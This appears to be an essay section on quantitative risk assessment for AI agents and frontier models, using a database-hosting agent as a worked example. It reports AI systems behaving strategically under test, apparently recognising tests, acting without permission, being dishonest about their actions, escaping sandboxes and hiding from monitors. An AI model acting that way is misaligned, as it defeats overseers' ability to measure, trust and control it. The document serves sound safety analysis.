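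Suppose an assessor gives a 5% chance that an agent is strategic and behaves perfectly in every test. The other 95% is divided equally between an agent that never fails and one that fails 1% of the time. If the agent then passes 300 tests, the agent that fails 1% of the time becomes much less likely, because it would pass them all only 5% of the time. The other two possibilities become more likely, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of a strategic agent rises from 5% to 9%. The clean record therefore reduces the assessor's concern about mistakes but increases the concern about strategy. To lower the probability of a strategic agent, the assessor would need evidence that such an agent could not fake, such as its behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

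### Bounding harm by capability and access

An assessor who cannot predict what an agent will choose can instead ask what is the worst it could do. Brown and Cox recommend a similar approach for infrastructure, which is to calculate which investments best help a system withstand the worst attacks an adversary is capable of, instead of asking experts to guess where terrorists will strike. An AI system's abilities and its access to tools, data and money limit the harm it could do.

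For each task, the hosting company could give its agent a temporary password that opens one customer's live database and no backups. If the agent deletes the database, the company can restore it from a backup in four hours, so a shop that sells $20,000 of goods an hour would lose $80,000 in sales. This limit is the same whether the agent misread an instruction, an attacker tricked it or it had a goal of its own. The company can check the limit by testing the password controls and timing a restoration, without needing a theory of the agent's motives.

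The limit for a whole year is less reassuring, because the loss would be $16 million if the agent deleted a database in each of its 200 risky tasks. The company would presumably stop it long before then. If the company runs at most five tasks at once and halts them all after the first deletion, the worst loss is $400,000. Being able to halt the agent quickly therefore lowers the bound more than any estimate of how often it misbehaves.

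Bounds are cautious by design. In the original event tree, the agent causes an average of 0.01 data losses a year, so at $80,000 each the expected loss is $800 a year. The bound is $400,000, which is 500 times as high. If the company refused to use any agent whose worst case exceeded its benefits, it would reject one that saved $300,000 a year. The bound is most useful when the company has no trustworthy estimate of the agent's behaviour, or could not survive the worst case.

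A bound can also fail. The company's figure covers only deletion, but an agent that slowly corrupted a database might spoil the backups too before anyone noticed. The password controls might also have a flaw. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the agent gets past them and does $100 million of damage across all the customers would add $10,000 a year to the expected loss, far more than the $800 from ordinary accidents. That probability may not stay fixed, because a more capable agent is better at finding flaws. Isolation, another limit on access, failed in the Hugging Face incident.

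Limits on ability are harder to verify than limits on access. If a model fails at a dangerous task, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may have held back. An assessor who relies on inability should therefore have testers try hard to elicit the ability, using good tools and extra training of the model, and repeat the attempt after each update.

Caution sacrifices more benefit with a general-purpose model than with the hosting company's agent. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot detailed questions about viruses, and one of them wants to cause an outbreak. If the developer removes the chatbot's ability to answer, it no longer has to predict what that person will do, but it also denies answers to the other 99,999, some of whom may be working on vaccines. It could instead give the full model only to people whose identity and employer it has checked. That would restore most of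 the benefit, but the developer would again have to estimate how often a dangerous person could pass the check.

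## Using and reviewing an assessment when deciding on deployment

The hosting company could use its estimate to choose between safeguards or between two vendors' agents, or to decide whether to let any agent work on live databases.

### Ranking, comparing and approving

The company now knows that its original estimate of 0.01 data losses a year was too low, because wrong labels can defeat both safeguards and the reviewer sometimes approves a whole session in advance. Including both problems raises the estimate to 0.0525 losses a year, with 0.0475 from the 190 tasks with ordinary approval and 0.005 from the 10 with advance approval. Suppose the company will accept at most 0.02 losses a year, or one in 50 years. Suppose also that its list of scenarios still omits one that adds 0.015, such as the agent deleting old backups shortly before a disk fails.

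| Change to the safeguards | Estimated losses per year | True losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0525 | 0.0675 |
| Approve each command separately | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Show the reviewer the command instead of the label | 0.0145 | 0.0295 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.025 |

Leaving out the scenario does not change the ranking. Whether or not the scenario is included, showing the reviewer the command prevents 0.038 losses a year, about 15 times as many as separate approvals do. But leaving it out makes the last two rows appear to meet the limit of 0.02, when neither does.

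Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suspected that many current methods produce lower bounds of this kind. These estimates are still useful for comparing safeguards, but setting or enforcing a threshold requires an upper bound or a worst case.

A lower bound on risk can justify rejecting a deployment but not approving it. The company's present arrangement exceeds the limit on the listed scenarios alone, so the company can reject it without looking for more scenarios, as long as it has not overestimated the risk from those listed. Omitting scenarios can also distort the ranking of safeguards. Storing backups where the agent cannot delete them would prevent the 0.015 losses a year that the company's model leaves out, so the model would show no benefit from this safeguard.

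A comparison between two systems is fair only if the assessor has studied both equally well. If the assessor found twelve scenarios for one vendor's agent and five for another's, the second agent may look safer only because the assessor examined it less closely. Running the same tests on successive versions of one model avoids much of this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI could make that decision without estimating how much harm either model would cause.

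To apply a threshold, the company also has to decide how sure it needs to be that the true frequency is below it. Suppose it makes both changes and is 90% confident that the true frequency lies within a factor of four of 0.01. If its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, there is still a 21% chance that the true frequency exceeds 0.02. To bring that chance down to 5%, the company would need a central estimate of 0.005.

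The company should choose both the limit and the required confidence before it sees the result. Otherwise, it may choose values because the agent already meets them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual order in risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria while planning and compares the risk with them only after the analysis.

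### Legal duties

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, concerns providers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and specialists disagree about which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore use different methods and both claim to comply. The AI Act also bans some uses of AI, and a regulator can enforce these bans without estimating probabilities.

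California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and to publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, the Act treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

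This definition gives a number for severity but not for probability. Suppose 1,000 companies used agents like the hosting company's, each averaging 0.01 accidents a year, with the lognormal losses assumed earlier (a median of $1 million and σ = 2). Each year there would be about a 0.3% chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion. People could reasonably disagree about whether such an accident is plausible enough to count. The hosting company only uses a model, so the duty to assess would fall on the model's developer.

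New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Federal law could replace such state rules. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI called in June 2026 for a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks. Under this proposal, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release, so the developer would still decide how much risk to accept.

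A developer can also face legal action under older and more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has ruled yet. If the state wins, developers will have a strong reason to check every safety claim they publish, and perhaps to publish fewer of them.

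### What developers do

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, instead of limits on the probability of harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, neither in terms of probability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

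Other developers use similar language. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind's safety councils conduct a review when an alert threshold is reached. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, three early policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

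A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model in September. It limited access to the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

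Jackson and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. In the earlier ransomware example, the same AI system led to expected damage of $173 million a year if every criminal group had full access and $87 million if only 30% did. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm people will do with it, but a capability threshold would not distinguish these two situations because the model's capabilities are the same in both.

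OpenAI also uses procedural rules. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An outsider could much more easily check whether staff met that deadline than whether the company had "sufficiently" reduced a risk.

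The probabilities of catastrophe reported in the news tend to be personal opinions. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause human extinction at about 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A company could not compare this figure with a deployment limit because it concerns the whole future of AI rather than the release of one model.

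### Putting the numbers into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer still has to say what risk it would consider unacceptable. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

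Jackson and colleagues see risk models as evidence for such an argument. After making both changes, the hosting company might claim that its agent will cause at most one permanent data loss in 50 years. It would support this with four narrower claims:

- The agent attempts a destructive action in at most 1% of risky tasks.
- The check and the reviewer together stop at least 99.5% of attempts.
- The list of scenarios omits nothing that would add much to the total.
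- The agent and its tasks will stay as they were during the assessment.

The 1% and the 99.5% come from tests, and the event tree combines them into an expected 0.01 losses over 200 tasks. The claim about the list of scenarios needs other evidence, such as a record of how the company searched for them, and the claim about the future needs a rule for stopping if the agent or its tasks change.

The argument itself may also be wrong. Let w be the probability that it contains a serious flaw, p the risk if it is sound, and p′ the risk if it is not. Then:

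overall risk = (1 − w) × p + w × p′

Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, and the developer is 99% sure that the reasoning is sound. If the chance would be 1 in 1,000 with flawed reasoning, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, so lowering the one-in-a-million estimate would barely reduce the overall risk.

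In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) The company regards full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

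The documents would cover the model's alignment training, the sandbox that isolates it, and live monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in Chinese, describes the review. Another team member looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

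A PRA could make the dissent more precise. Suppose the training team says that the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100 and that monitoring misses 1 in 20 of those failures, so the risk of an undetected failure is 1 in 2,000 per run. The dissenter might reply that an agent able to escape the sandbox is also better at hiding, so monitoring would miss half of the failures and the risk would be 1 in 200. Both sides would then know that they disagree about one conditional probability, the chance that monitoring misses a failure when one occurs, and could design a test for it.

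Apollo Research is assessing four claims about subversion by AI models inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the claim about detection is false, the absence of observed attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the levels of confidence in the four claims as if the claims were independent.

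### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Supporters of numerical thresholds want to compare risks and hold developers to account. A regulator can use estimates of probability and harm to compare AI-enabled attacks with established threats. A developer that publishes a limit in advance also has less room to reinterpret it when a profitable model is ready. Jackson and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

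Common limits might also reduce competitive pressure, because a developer that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help locate the thresholds. These thresholds would be numerical but would not be limits on risk, and OpenAI leaves their exact level open.

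Critics worry about false precision. If an assessor is 90% confident that the annual probability of a catastrophe lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the estimate cannot show whether the risk meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Adding detail to the model may only make the estimate look more precise, and several of the workshop's participants doubted that current data justified more complexity.

One reply is that calling the risk "acceptable" hides the same uncertainty. The assessor could instead publish the whole range and require its upper end to meet the limit. That rule would reject this system even if its true risk were only 1 in 100,000, so someone has to decide whether the developer or the public should bear the burden of the uncertainty. For a harm as severe as an epidemic, there is a good case for placing it on the developer, who can usually pay for more evidence more easily than the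 public can.

The other worry is pressure to produce a low number. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, complained that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Pressure can affect an estimate without anybody lying. Suppose the true frequency of an accident is 0.04 a year, and a team builds five equally defensible models with independent errors. Each model's estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of four of the true frequency. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 0.015, so a team that reports it will meet a limit of 0.02.

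A company can reduce this bias by committing to one method before seeing any results, or by publishing all five. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning independent evaluators at random, so that a developer cannot pick a lenient one. They also note that thresholds fixed in advance probably need simple, repeatable models. Capability thresholds are open to the same bias, since a company can choose an easy test or interpret "sufficiently" in its own favor. If the calculation is published, an outsider can at least change an input and see whether the decision still holds.

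Numerical limits are therefore most useful for failures that happen often enough to measure, such as the hosting agent's attempted deletions. For catastrophes, an estimate can justify rejecting a system whose listed risks are already too high, but a low estimate should not be enough to approve one. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and her co-authors want deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else.

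### Disclosure and updating

Outsiders need access to the evidence to check an assessment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The firms can receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

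The terms of publication matter as much as the assessor's access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers of the reports should therefore check which claims Apollo could not support publicly.

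Publishing a risk model in full can be dangerous when it describes how to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies also see detailed scenarios and parameters. They add that nobody should audit a model they helped to build. Some participants wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have fixed it, because a company that fears a lawsuit may choose not to write the scenario down. This protection should probably require the company to act on the risk as well, or disclosure could become an easy way to avoid responsibility.

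Assessments also go out of date. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its model reports at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Regular reviews catch slow changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but six months is a long time in this field. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The workshop's participants generally preferred updating assessments in response to events, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption.

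A developer may also need to suspend a system before anyone has revised the estimate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

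### Reviewing the hosting company's assessment

Suppose the hosting company sends an outside auditor its original assessment, with an estimate of 0.01 losses a year and a limit of 0.02. The auditor works through eight checks.

| Check | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Scope | The estimate assumes 200 risky tasks a year, but the company expects 400 next year. |
| Missing scenarios | The tree omits advance approvals and the deletion of old backups. |
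| Dependence | One wrong label can defeat both the check and the reviewer. |
| Source of each probability | The 1% comes from 3 failures in 300 tests, and the reviewer's 10% from a random sample of commands. |
| Test conditions | The agent seems to have recognised half of the tests. |
| Assumed responses | The company assumes that the reviewer stays equally careful if the check improves. |
| Sensitivity | Wrong labels account for most of the risk. |
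| Update | The assessment has no expiry date and would continue to apply to new versions of the agent. |

Wrong labels and advance approvals raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.0525 losses a year. If the agent never fails in a test it recognises, its true rate of destructive attempts is 2% instead of 1%, and the estimate doubles to 0.105. If recognition has no effect, the estimate stays at 0.0525. The auditor does not need to settle which is true, because both figures exceed the limit even before the number of tasks doubles.

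The company then shows the reviewer each command and ends advance approvals. With 200 tasks, the estimate falls to between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how recognition affects the agent. With 400 tasks, it is between 0.02 and 0.04, so the agent still fails. More tests of the same kind would have the same bias.

A better option is to add a safeguard that makes the decision less sensitive to the agent's behaviour. The company moves its backups to a system the agent cannot reach, and practises restoring databases that the agent has damaged. If restoration fails 5% of the time, then even at 0.04 deletions a year, customers would permanently lose data only 0.002 times a year, a tenth of the limit. The agent can also no longer delete old backups. It could still corrupt data slowly, so the auditor requires regular comparisons between live data and older copies.

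The auditor can now recommend approving the current version of the agent for six months, at up to 400 risky tasks a year. The approval ends early if the developer updates the model, the company gives the agent a new tool, or a destructive command gets past both safeguards. Even at 0.04 deletions a year, the chance of one within six months is 2%, so if one happens, the company should suspect that the estimate was too low and stop the agent until it finds the cause, even if it has restored the customer's data.
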